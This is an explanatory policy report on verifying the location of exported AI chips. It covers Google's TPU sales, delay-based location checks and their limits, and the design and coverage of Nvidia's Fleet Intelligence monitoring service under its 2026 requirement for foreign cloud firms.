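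Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that sales of Google's TPUs, including related hardware and software, will grow from $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026). The estimate excludes customers who use the chips through Google's cloud. According to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*, a Russian trade report, Google Cloud's chief executive Thomas Kurian described three ways of making money from TPUs: renting them out in the cloud, selling them for use in customers' data centres, and selling them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone.

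Who operates the machines differs from deal to deal, and is often unclear:

- Oracle, which runs a rival cloud, will offer TPUs to its own customers from 2027. Oracle says that it will provide the power, cooling and data-centre networking. Parekh (2026), in *Google’s TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*, cites a report by The Information that Oracle is buying the chips. Oracle would then be both owner and, most likely, operator.
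- The AI company Anthropic gets TPUs through Broadcom, which designs them together with Google. ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* reports that Anthropic will buy them and that the neocloud Fluidstack will house them. Parekh, citing Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, instead describes five-year leases worth $161.2 billion.
- Crux AI, the company that Blackstone is backing with $5 billion, plans to bring 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity into service in 2027. ServerNews reports that it was recruiting a head of data-centre operations, so it probably means to run some sites itself. It also plans to build others and hand them over to tenants.
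- Meta uses TPUs to run AI models for its products. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* puts them in Meta's buildings, but the article itself says it is unclear where they are.

Whether Anthropic buys or leases its TPUs matters for tracking. A lessor still owns the equipment and wants it back in good condition, and leases commonly forbid the customer from moving it without permission. If Parekh describes the filing accurately, someone other than Anthropic has a financial reason to know where those TPUs are for the next five years. This might be Broadcom or a financing company, not necessarily Google.

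It is hard to find a public statement on whether Google still monitors TPUs in other companies' data centres. Kurian spoke at length about the sales on Alphabet's earnings call in October 2026, but *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) mentions neither monitoring nor who operates the machines. Oracle's announcement doesn't mention monitoring by Google either.

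Monitoring sold hardware would be easier for Google than for a company that sells only chips. Kurian said that TPU customers buy a whole system, with system software, compilers and optical networking. If these systems depend on a hardware database, as Google's own TPUv4 supercomputers do, each installation will contain a detailed inventory of its hardware, maintained by software Google wrote. But Google won't necessarily be able to read the inventory. A customer could run the software without sending anything back, and a bank or a rival cloud company may well insist on this.

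The Straits Times reports that one of Google's new systems, the TPU 8tx, is for confidential work by government agencies and companies in regulated industries, and will be available in 2027. If some of these customers keep it disconnected from the internet, Google will know as little about those TPUs as Nvidia knows about its offline GPUs.

If Google tracks the TPUs it has sold, that would be a much better precedent for Nvidia than the practice Reuters reported, though it would only cover the easier cases. The known customers, such as Oracle, Anthropic and Meta, are large American companies that want more chips from Google and have little reason to hide the ones they have. Tracking chips sold to a shell company in Southeast Asia would be much harder, and there is no sign that Google has sold TPUs to anyone like that.

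## How can a seller tell from a distance where a chip is?

A seller can send messages to the chips in a data centre and time the replies, a method called delay-based verification. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must have come from nearby. Researchers developed most such schemes for cloud storage customers who want to know whether their provider has moved their data abroad to save money. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, applied the idea to export controls in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Nvidia's location software also uses time delays, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

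An undated outline with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on that paper and on interviews with seven professors. It divides the method into seven steps:

1. The verifier sets up landmark servers at known places, or rents them from cloud companies. It needs more of them near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks time messages to one another. Because the verifier knows how far apart they are, it can draw a curve for each landmark that converts a delay into a maximum likely distance.
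3. The chip's owner sets up its network to let the messages through, since firewalls normally block them.
4. The chip opens an encrypted connection to one landmark and proves its identity with a key and certificate from the factory. That landmark gives the chip's address to others near the place where the chip is supposed to be.
5. Each landmark times several exchanges with the chip, typically 20, and keeps the shortest round-trip time.
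6. The landmarks convert their times into distances and combine them into a region where the chip probably is.
7. The landmarks repeat the measurements over hours or days, and the verifier flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

The landmark has to check the GPU's identity and time its response in the same exchange. Most GPUs can't run this procedure alone, so the server's main processor (its CPU) handles the internet traffic and relays messages to and from the GPU. Suppose a smuggler leaves an ordinary server in Singapore and ships the GPU to Shenzhen. If the landmark checks a signature once and then times unsigned messages, the server in Singapore can answer those itself, and the GPU will seem to be close by. The landmark should therefore send a new random number each time and stop the clock only when the GPU's signature on that number comes back. The server in Singapore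 can't produce the signature, so it has to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait. The seven-step outline likewise limits the CPU to relaying messages that the GPU has signed.

In this arrangement, only the landmark needs an accurate clock. Alternatively, the chip could do the timing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for AI hardware with stronger built-in security, describes a device that contacts a landmark without identifying itself and works out its own location. It then signs a limited statement, for example that it is in an allowed area. The owner reveals less this way, but the verifier has to trust the device's clock and software as well as its key.

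### The distance bound

Let t be the round-trip time and v the speed of the signal. In that time the signal can cover at most v × t, out and back, so the distance d between the landmark and the chip satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2

No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. For each extra millisecond of round-trip time, the chip could therefore be up to 150 km farther away, or 100 km if the signal travels by fibre.

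Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply from a chip after 4 ms. The chip is at most 300 × 4 / 2 = 600 km away, or 400 km by fibre. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 2 × 2,600 / 300 ≈ 17 ms, or 26 ms by fibre. The Chinese island of Hainan is closer, at nearly 2,000 km, but a reply from there would take at least about 13 ms. So the chip isn't in China. It could be outside Singapore, though, because the 600 km circle also includes Kuala Lumpur and a large part of Sumatra. A second landmark, in Kuala Lumpur, would narrow this down, since the chip has to be inside both circles.

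In an IAPS example based on real network measurements, a message took 4.665 ms to travel one way between data centres in Tokyo and Osaka. At fibre speed, that means a chip in Tokyo would be at most 933 km from a landmark in Osaka, and IAPS concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be in China. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 ms, which raises the maximum distance to 4,848 km, so the chip could be almost anywhere in China.

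The Tokyo result depends on which signal speed the verifier assumes. At the physical limit, the same reading allows a distance of up to 1,400 km, and parts of north-eastern China are closer to Osaka than that. IAPS considered using the physical limit because no signal can exceed it. But after trying it on some real measurements, IAPS expected that chips in their declared locations would often respond too slowly to pass, perhaps more than half the time.

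Messages usually take longer than either speed implies, because cables don't run straight and internet providers don't always choose the shortest path. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of about 7,500. It also reports an average round-trip time of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At fibre speed, a message could travel 35,600 km and back in 356 ms. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so this measurement can't rule out any location.

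### Sites near a border

If a landmark in Hanoi gets a reply from a chip in 4 ms, the chip could be in Vietnam or China. A 4 ms round trip allows a distance of up to 600 km at the speed of light, or 400 km by fibre, and the Chinese city of Nanning is a little over 300 km away. The Chinese border is roughly 140 km from Hanoi, so ruling out China at the physical limit would require a reply in less than 2 × 140 / 300 ≈ 0.9 ms. A data centre in Hanoi might manage this with a direct connection to the landmark, but it would fail every time if its traffic passed through a distant exchange, even if its owner were honest.

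A landmark can show that a chip is outside restricted territory only if the upper bound on the chip's distance from the landmark is shorter than the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted territory. IAPS expects that several landmarks each would probably be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia and parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, one landmark might cover only a single metropolitan area. IAPS thinks several dozen landmarks would be enough worldwide just to show that chips aren't in restricted countries. AI Frontiers cites earlier research that puts the number needed for good accuracy worldwide at under 500.

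### Why a short time proves more than a long one

The holder of a chip can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a fast reply is evidence that the chip is close. A slow reply is only a reason to ask questions, because the chip might be in Shenzhen, the network might be busy, or the data centre might have a slow firewall.

If a delay measurement looks wrong, the verifier can start with simple checks, such as repeating it at another time of day, tracing the path that the messages take, or asking the internet provider about an odd route. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests running delay-based checks continuously to detect problems first, followed by video inspections and, for serious anomalies, a visit. In one kind of video inspection, the data centre's staff walk through the building with a camera while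 an auditor tells them where to go. The auditor also gives them unexpected tasks, such as holding up a code, because AI can now generate a convincing live video of a data centre.

A smuggler gains little by adding delay if the verifier treats each response time as an upper limit on the chip's distance. The delay enlarges the area where the chip could be, perhaps to the whole globe, which AI Frontiers notes would itself look suspicious. IAPS proposes a fixed cut-off in milliseconds. If a chip takes longer than that to respond, the verifier can't rule out that it is in a restricted country.

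Added delay is more useful to a smuggler if the verifier tries to estimate the chip's exact position. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a method that uses past data from each landmark to find the chip's most likely location. Such methods can be more precise, but they treat a long delay as a sign of distance, so a smuggler can move the estimate to a chosen place by delaying the messages to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which attackers shifted a location by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. For export controls, the plain bound on distance is safer, even though it is less precise.

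A holder can also make a chip seem closer than it is by reducing the network delay that the verifier expects. The seven-step outline bases its calibration curve on ordinary internet traffic and sets it so that about 95 percent of the measured distances fall below it. The other 5 percent are farther away than the curve allows, and a smuggler can get the same result by renting dark fibre, which is spare optical cable without other people's traffic. IAPS estimates that a line of about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. One line could serve thousands of smuggled chips.

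The plain bound holds even if the chip's holder uses dark fibre, because 200 km per millisecond already assumes a perfectly straight fibre with no delays. To beat that speed, the holder would need a faster medium, such as laser links between satellites. IAPS thinks this may not be feasible, because converting the signal from fibre to laser and back also takes time. A verifier who is still worried can assume 300 km per millisecond instead, though this will cause more false alarms.

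The landmarks themselves may be an easier target. An attacker who hacks a landmark can make it report any response time, including impossibly short ones. In one study that IAPS cites, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. The seven-step outline recommends an algorithm that tolerates false reports from some landmarks, and software that verifies that each landmark is running the right program. Neither requires changing the AI chips. Landmarks inside a restricted country would give more precise results, but that country's agents could also gain physical access to the servers.

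### The time a chip takes to sign

The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature. If that takes 10 ms, the measurement can show only that the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark, even if both are in the same building. A landmark in Singapore could still rule out China if the signal's round trip took less than about 3 ms, but a landmark in Hanoi never could, because China is much less than 1,500 km away.

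Subtracting the signing time s, as measured in a laboratory, gives a tighter bound, d ≤ v × (t − s) / 2, but this is valid only if no holder can ever sign in less than s. Suppose a smuggler cuts the signing time from 10 ms to 4 ms, perhaps by running the chip above its rated speed. The landmark still subtracts 10 ms, so the smuggler has 6 ms to spare and can move the chip 900 km (600 km by fibre) without changing the result. That is far enough to take it from Hanoi to well beyond Nanning. Without the subtraction, the bound is looser but remains true whatever the holder does.

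A verifier can safely subtract only the unavoidable part of the signing time, which is hard to establish for a chip whose design is secret. Distance bounding, another solution from cryptography, moves the slow calculations outside the timed part of the exchange. The chip first commits to secret random values. It then answers a rapid series of challenges that need almost no computing, and finally signs a record of the whole exchange. For this to work, the GPU itself must respond quickly and predictably, without sharing the secret values with the CPU. IAPS describes the cryptography only in broad terms and leaves the choice of protocol to later work.

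### What researchers have measured

Supporters of location verification often cite a demonstration on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used Google Cloud Run servers as landmarks. Cloud Run is a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says working prototypes exist on H100s, while Avellar and Grunewald describe the prototype as rudimentary. None of the three sources gives the number of chips, their distance from the landmarks, the round-trip times or the error in the estimated locations.

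The demonstration is therefore evidence that an H100 can take part in such an exchange and that a verifier can rent the landmarks, but not that anyone can tell a chip in Hanoi from one in Nanning. Ordinary cloud servers may also not be the best landmarks. The seven-step outline recommends data centres with direct connections to the chip owners' internet providers, because private networks can add delay.

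*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports measurements from 2026 of how long messages took to travel between rented GPU servers and landmarks with published positions, most of them in RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measurement probes. Timings from 168 probes placed a server with a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, within 44 km of the data centre that the provider had named. The round trip to the nearest probe took 0.79 ms, so the server was at most 79 km from it by fibre.

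The results were less precise elsewhere. For a server with an older V100, 167 probes gave a location within 270 km of the declared site, because the nearest reliable probe was farther away. In a test on a server in Sofia, 30 landmarks responded and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. That ruled out New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik. The paper rules out Reykjavik on the grounds that the server's internet provider is Bulgarian.

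A 169th probe also responded for the B200, with a round-trip time of under a millisecond. Its registered position was too far away for this to be physically possible, so the position was presumably wrong, and the probe was excluded from the analysis. A verifier needs enough landmarks to notice such mistakes, because a landmark with the wrong registered position could make a smuggled chip appear to be in an permitted location even if nobody had hacked the landmark.

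For export controls, the experiment has two larger gaps. The false locations it tested were cities like Sydney and Singapore, which are much easier to rule out than the other side of a nearby border. The B200's times also came from ordinary connection attempts to the host server, which needed no signature from the GPU, so they show where the server connects to the internet. The GPU could in principle be somewhere else.

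Older experiments on ordinary internet servers suggest how precisely chips could be located. The seven-step outline cites a 2022 study with a median error below 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks, and a 2024 study with similar precision in the United States, using 450. IAPS mentions a median below 10 km where landmarks are very well placed. But half of the errors are larger than the median, and Europe and the United States have unusually good networks. In countries with less developed networks, providers may send even domestic traffic through foreign exchanges, which makes chips harder to locate.

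### Other ways to locate a chip

Timing locates a device less precisely than most other methods, but it is harder to fake. The table's precision figures come from IAPS, except the one for neighbouring machines, which follows from the distance bound.

| Method | Precision | How a holder could fake it | Extra equipment at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | About 3 to 100 m | Broadcast false satellite signals | Receiver and antenna |
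| Nearby Wi-Fi or mobile transmitters | About 50 to 500 m | Imitate the transmitters | Antenna |
| IP address | Varies | Relay traffic through another country | None |
| Delay to landmark servers | About 10 to 1,000 km | Use a faster connection or take over landmarks | None |
| Delay between neighbouring machines | 150 m per microsecond | Move the whole group | A trusted device |

Satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. They are also easy to imitate, because ordinary GPS signals aren't encrypted. IAPS cites researchers who built a working device for faking them for about $200, and others who steered a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

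Europe's Galileo satellites can send signals that are signed to prevent forgery. The seven-step outline suggests using them at sites near borders, where delays may not locate a chip precisely enough. The owner would have to install an antenna, but the AI chip wouldn't need to change. Someone could still receive genuine signals in Singapore and forward them to Shenzhen, making a chip there appear to be in Singapore. IAPS mentions a similar weakness in encrypted satellite systems.

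An IP address is the easiest thing to check, but a VPN or proxy can disguise it. The route a chip's messages take is a little more informative, because a verifier can see some of the routers along the way. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia and its messages pass through a router in Guangzhou, the verifier has reason to investigate. IAPS expects such methods to catch only careless smugglers, so they are better used as a further check when a delay looks suspicious.

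Machines in the same building can also time messages to each other. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that a landmark can be a trusted device, and that one very close to the chip can give high precision. An inspector could visit a single device, confirm where it is and seal it in place, and the chips around it could then prove that they are still nearby. *V-GAP* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes a similar trusted machine, called a location anchor host, that produces evidence of location for the programs running on it or near it. The draft also allows for combining several sources of location into one estimate with a quality rating.

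This would spare the verifier from building landmarks in every city, but the signing time matters much more over short distances. At the speed of light, a millisecond spent on a signature adds as much delay as 150 km of distance, so neighbouring machines would need special circuits or distance bounding to prove that they share a building.

### Stolen keys and altered firmware

Delay-based verification locates whatever device holds the chip's key. Nvidia's confidential computing protects that key, but *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that Nvidia didn't design it to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Attackers might be able to extract the key with laser microscopes or with focused ion beams, which can make very small cuts in a chip. They could then leave a decoy in Singapore that signs every challenge while the real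 chip runs in Shenzhen. Since every GPU has its own key, they would have to repeat the extraction on each one without damaging it, so smuggling thousands of chips this way would be expensive.

One defence is to add physical protection around the key, but this requires new hardware. Tee and Happel propose a defence that works on existing chips, using the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between any two GPUs. Their program makes the parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the parts reach it differs slightly from one GPU to the next, which gives each GPU a fingerprint.

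Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer would run the program with many starting numbers and store the results. Later, a landmark would send the GPU one of these numbers, time the reply and compare the result with the stored one. It would use each number only once, like the nonce in attestation.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200 GPUs, with two starting numbers and ten runs for each. They stored eight of every ten runs and used the other two to identify the GPU. They identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match of two runs.

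This is a promising way to recognise a GPU, although Tee and Happel tested only 24 units and haven't shown that the fingerprint stays the same after transport or at different temperatures. It is far too slow for locating one, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A smuggler who could speed it up by one percent would gain 29 ms, more than the 26 ms a signal needs to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back by fibre. Tee and Happel acknowledge this kind of attack and say that more research is needed before anyone relies on the method.

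Altered firmware could have the same effect as a stolen key. Someone might install an old version with a known flaw and use the flaw to make the GPU sign false statements, or to copy its key. The usual defence is rollback protection, which stops a chip from running outdated firmware. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), H100s appear to have this protection, but it probably isn't secure enough, so a verifier might need new chips. With existing chips, the verifier can refuse reports from outdated firmware, but this only helps if the flaw doesn't also let someone falsify the version the GPU reports.

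### Chips that don't respond

The owner of a chip can block the landmarks' messages. Giving each chip several landmark addresses helps with accidental failures, and a sales contract can require the owner to keep the connection open. These measures need no new hardware, but they don't stop an owner who intends to break the contract.

Under a stronger proposal, the chip would slow down or stop working until it passes a location check. IAPS notes that to enforce this itself, the chip could need a reliable clock that measures the time since its last successful check. The seven-step outline says this function may require tamper-resistant hardware in future chips, and recommends using it only after thorough testing of the system's accuracy and security. Without that testing, a broken cable or a badly calibrated landmark could shut down an honest customer's data centre.

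In a data centre that is deliberately kept offline, a trusted device inside the building could time messages over the local network and give its signed results to an inspector on each visit. This would require new equipment at the site, but not necessarily new chips.

The seven-step outline would account for chips that are switched off for good reasons by requiring owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning, which again relies on their word. Avellar and Grunewald describe a check that doesn't need the chip to be running. The US government would pick serial numbers at random, ask owners to send those chips to a nearby embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours, and return them after checking them.

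A seller can detect a large diversion by requesting a few chips at random. If a company has moved 10 percent of its chips to another country, a random request for 20 has an 88 percent chance of including at least one of the moved chips. Data centres already know how to remove individual GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. The method doesn't require new hardware, but it needs a register of who owns which chip, and staff who can recognise a replica or a chip with a false serial number. The staff could switch a chip on and check its attestation, which is harder to forge than a label.

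Chips in transit or in a warehouse can't respond either, so a smuggler can divert them before the first measurement. Avellar and Grunewald propose checking the paperwork for this stage, including carriers' tracking data, bills of lading and warehouse receipts, but they rate the effectiveness of these checks as low because smugglers can forge the documents. A deadline for the first reply after delivery would also help and wouldn't need new hardware, but a smuggler could still move the chips unnoticed before the deadline.

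## What has Nvidia built, and what does it now require of buyers?

Nvidia's tool for tracking sold chips is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that began as an optional aid for data-centre operators. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies will have to use it. On recent chips, the service can prove which GPU is responding, but according to its public documentation, the customer enters that GPU's location.

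### What Nvidia has said about tracking

In May 2025, Nvidia's public position was that it couldn't track its products after selling them. By December 2025, it had built and privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to sources in a Reuters article carried by The Standard. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would use the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to locate a chip about as accurately as other internet-based services can. Customers could choose whether to install it.

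Nvidia's official statement was more cautious, describing a service for monitoring a fleet's health and inventory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could find a GPU's physical location. Nvidia's December post presented an opt-in service for spotting overheating, power spikes and failing parts, and mentioned location only as a way to group machines on a dashboard. Nvidia also said in the post that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, backdoors or kill switches (functions that let an outside party disable a chip remotely). It had reason to stress this because US calls for location verification had led China's cybersecurity regulator to question the company about backdoors.

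Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that Nvidia's software detects where the processors are, but that it may be of limited use against smugglers because it is opt-in.

Nvidia's statements can be reconciled. An owner can install software that reports a GPU's location even if the GPU has no tracking hardware, but Nvidia can't track the chip unless the owner installs the software.

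Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in 2026, after trials with cloud companies including Lambda and IREN. Nvidia's technical post on the release is about faults and wasted capacity and doesn't mention smuggling or export controls. In early October 2026, MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia about tracking. Infobae reports that Nvidia avoided the question and sent a statement calling the known diversion of controlled US products insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

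Representative Foster, who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, told the magazine that Nvidia representatives had said in private technical discussions that they could of course carry out the bill's anti-smuggling measures, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account or respond to requests for comment. If he is right, the representatives were more confident than the semiconductor industry association Nvidia belongs to, which had called the requirements potentially unworkable.

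Foster supports the bill and is describing a private conversation, so his account is only modest evidence. It is also unclear which measures the representatives meant. The bill would accept site inspections and sworn company declarations as well as signals from the chip, and agreeing to inspections is a much smaller step than agreeing to locate chips remotely. Foster said he hadn't asked why Nvidia didn't adopt tracking voluntarily if it was technically possible.

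### How Fleet Intelligence works

The service depends on an agent, a small program that runs in the background on each GPU server. Nvidia's *Usage* guide says that it should need less than 500 MB of memory and one percent of the processor's time. Between them, this guide, Nvidia's *Inventory* and Nvidia's *Architecture* describe how a server joins the service:

1. The operator installs the agent and gets an enrolment token, a kind of temporary password, from Nvidia's website.
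2. The agent checks that the server has a supported GPU, a recent enough driver and the necessary Nvidia tools.
3. The operator gives the agent the token, along with optional labels for the server's group and location. The agent exchanges the token for a credential that lets it send data to Nvidia.
4. The agent collects readings on the GPUs, and on the server's processor, memory, disks and network.
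5. It sends these readings to Nvidia's cloud, and the server appears on the operator's dashboard within about one to five minutes.

The agent gets its GPU readings from two existing open-source tools, GPUd and Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which report temperature, power use, memory errors and the condition of the links between GPUs. The dashboard shows these readings for a single machine, a data centre or the whole fleet, and can alert staff by email or Slack. An honest operator may want these features anyway. Nvidia quotes Lambda's chief scientific officer, Chuan Li, as saying that the alerts catch failures and early warning signs, but a customer's praise in a product announcement is weak evidence.

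The service also uses attestation to check each supported GPU's identity and firmware, once a day or on demand. The agent sends the GPU's signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with a Reference Integrity Manifest, a file of expected values that Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* instructions, Fleet Intelligence does this on systems that are not in confidential-computing mode.

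Nvidia says the service can't disable chips, because the agent only reads data and can't change a GPU's configuration or operation. Customers can check this in the agent's source code, which is public. They can also have the agent write sample output to a local file to see what it would send. The public code doesn't include the GPU's firmware, though, so customers still have to trust Nvidia that the firmware contains no kill switch.

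### Where the location comes from

Servers are grouped into compute zones, each meant to represent a region or data centre, according to Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* guide. The operator names the zone when setting up the agent. Nvidia's *Update compute zone* reference page shows that an administrator can then enter the zone's country, city, latitude and longitude. These fields are all optional, and a server without a zone appears as "Unassigned".

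If a company moved a rack of servers from Malaysia to Shenzhen, it could leave the zone's coordinates unchanged, and the dashboard would still show Malaysia. According to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, the inventory report also includes each server's public IP address. An auditor could compare that address with the declared location, though an IP address is weak evidence of where a server is.

Neither the public documentation nor the *Fleet Intelligence* release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.9 describe the delay-based location check that the Nvidia official mentioned to Reuters. In version 1.5, Nvidia started recording the delay when the agent sends machine information to Nvidia's servers, but for monitoring performance and troubleshooting. Nvidia may have dropped the location check, may not have released it yet, or may be running it on its own servers without documenting it.

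Nvidia's attestation already uses a fresh random number and a signed reply, which are some of the parts needed for a location check. Nvidia could time the exchange, but the result would be useful only if the GPU signed quickly and Nvidia's server was near it.

CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool that verifies which chips a cloud company has and where they are. It does verify which chips a company has, if the chips are recent. But in the documented design the holder types in the location, so the tool can't verify where the chips are unless Nvidia has added something to that design.

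Customers can download their inventory as a file with Nvidia's digital signature. An auditor can use the signature to check that Nvidia produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature can't show whether the customer entered the right coordinates.

### Which chips it covers

Nvidia launched the service for three generations of data-centre GPU and added two older ones in version 1.4. The agent can monitor all five, but attestation works only on the newest two.

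| Generation | Examples | Health and inventory | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, GB200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPUs | Yes | Yes |

H100s can attest in confidential computing, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't use this. The Nvidia official told Reuters in December 2025 that Blackwell chips have more security features for attestation than Hopper and Ampere, and that the company was examining options for the older generations.

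Without attestation, an auditor has to trust software that the owner controls to report the serial numbers in the inventory correctly. Because the agent is open source, an owner could modify it to report an H100 that has left the building. This is much harder with a B200, which has to sign its reply with a key that the owner doesn't have. An auditor therefore gets much weaker evidence about H100s than about B200s.

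Nvidia has also had to fix errors in the inventory. Until version 1.3, the service reported duplicate serial numbers for GB200s. Until version 1.4, the agent failed to send a server's initial record if the monitoring software couldn't detect one of the server's GPUs. It now reports the GPUs that the software can detect. An engineer looking for overheating chips might hardly notice such faults, but someone counting chips for an export-control audit could mistake them for missing or falsified entries.

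### Who sees the data, and what happens if it stops

The operator's staff see the data through an account on Nvidia's cloud portal. Cloud companies and their tenants can both receive alerts about the same machines, with separate notification settings. Nvidia, which hosts the service, also receives the data. It says it will collect anonymous information on faults from all users to help predict failures.

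The public documentation doesn't describe an account or data feed for BIS. The agency might ask the neocloud for a signed report or get the data from Nvidia, but older records may be gone. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says the service keeps data for 365 days by default and that the customer can change this. The default suits a maintenance tool, but an investigation into a chip that disappeared two years ago would need data kept for longer. Nvidia could set a minimum retention period in its terms for neoclouds.

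An administrator can disconnect a server with a single command that deletes the agent's credentials. The agent then sends nothing until someone enrols it again. Nvidia lists taking a machine out of service as an ordinary reason to do this. The documentation describes no effect on the GPU, which can presumably keep working.

The disconnection does leave a record. The service logs when each machine last reported and shows how many are online. A machine that an administrator deletes from the list still appears in inventory reports, with its removal date. The customer can also have the service remove machines that have been offline for a set time, and those stay in the reports too.

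A BIS auditor could therefore ask a neocloud what happened to 40 servers that stopped reporting in March. If the company says they broke down, the auditor can ask to see them.

A bigger gap is that the service lists only the machines that the customer has enrolled. To find the others, someone has to compare the list with Nvidia's sales records. Suppose a neocloud bought 8,000 GPUs and enrolled 7,200. An auditor could then ask about the other 800 by serial number. This would work for older chips too, unless the owner falsified their serial numbers. Press reports of the November announcement don't mention such a comparison, but it would be cheap and would need no new technology.

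### The November 2026 requirement

Accounts differ on who has to install the agent. TechRadar refers to non-US neoclouds in general, while CBS News says the requirement covers only some of them, but not how Nvidia will choose them. Neither report makes clear whether the requirement applies to chips that neoclouds have already received.

On either account, the requirement doesn't cover hyperscalers, American neoclouds, or the companies, universities and government agencies that buy GPUs for their own use. Some of these buyers pose little risk. It also leaves out resellers, which is more worrying because a shell company that doesn't claim to be a cloud business apparently has no duty to run the agent.

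Nvidia's planned site inspections after delivery would fill part of the gap in the location data for customers that do have to comply. An inspector can compare the machines in the room with those on the dashboard and check whether the zone's coordinates are correct on the day of the visit.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim to have counted every chip held by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US prosecutors are investigating (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She said those chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai. Megaspeed says it complies with export-control laws. Even if Huang's count was correct, somebody could have moved the chips afterwards.

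Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for breaking these terms. It has announced a new chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board, and a new vice president, who will lead a team that works with intelligence agencies to assess risks from customers and products. The compliance officer or the team could act on a suspicious gap in the data, but Nvidia hasn't said what they would do.

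Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The reports of the announcement don't say how many Nvidia GPUs are in use worldwide, but a few other figures give a sense of scale:

- Nvidia's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, has a fleet of hundreds of thousands of GPUs.
- Solstice, a single planned supercomputer for the US Department of Energy, will have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to Nvidia.
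- One company, Sharon AI, is deploying up to 68,000 Nvidia GPUs, as Nvidia reports in an announcement about projects in Australia.
- Warren told the hearing that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China.

If Warren's figure is roughly right, the service covers less than about 10 percent of the advanced GPUs Nvidia has sold, and probably much less, since China is only one of Nvidia's markets.

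The number of enrolled chips owned by foreign neoclouds is a better measure of the new requirement than the share of all GPUs, because an American operator with good records of its own adds little to export enforcement by joining. The reports don't break down the 100,000 by country or type of customer, and some of the total may come from American companies that chose to install the agent, such as Lambda, one of the early users. The total could rise quickly once the requirement takes effect, because a few large neoclouds would be enough to double it.

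### AMD, Intel and server makers

There is no sign that AMD or Intel has imposed a requirement like Nvidia's on foreign buyers. Intel offers an attestation service called Trust Authority, which can check Nvidia GPUs as well as Intel's own processors. For a GPU, the service creates a random number, collects the signed evidence and can send it to Nvidia's attestation service. It then copies Nvidia's findings into a token that Intel signs. A tenant can use the token to check the processor and GPU together, but it adds little to what an export official knows about the GPU, because the findings come from Nvidia and don't include the GPU's location.

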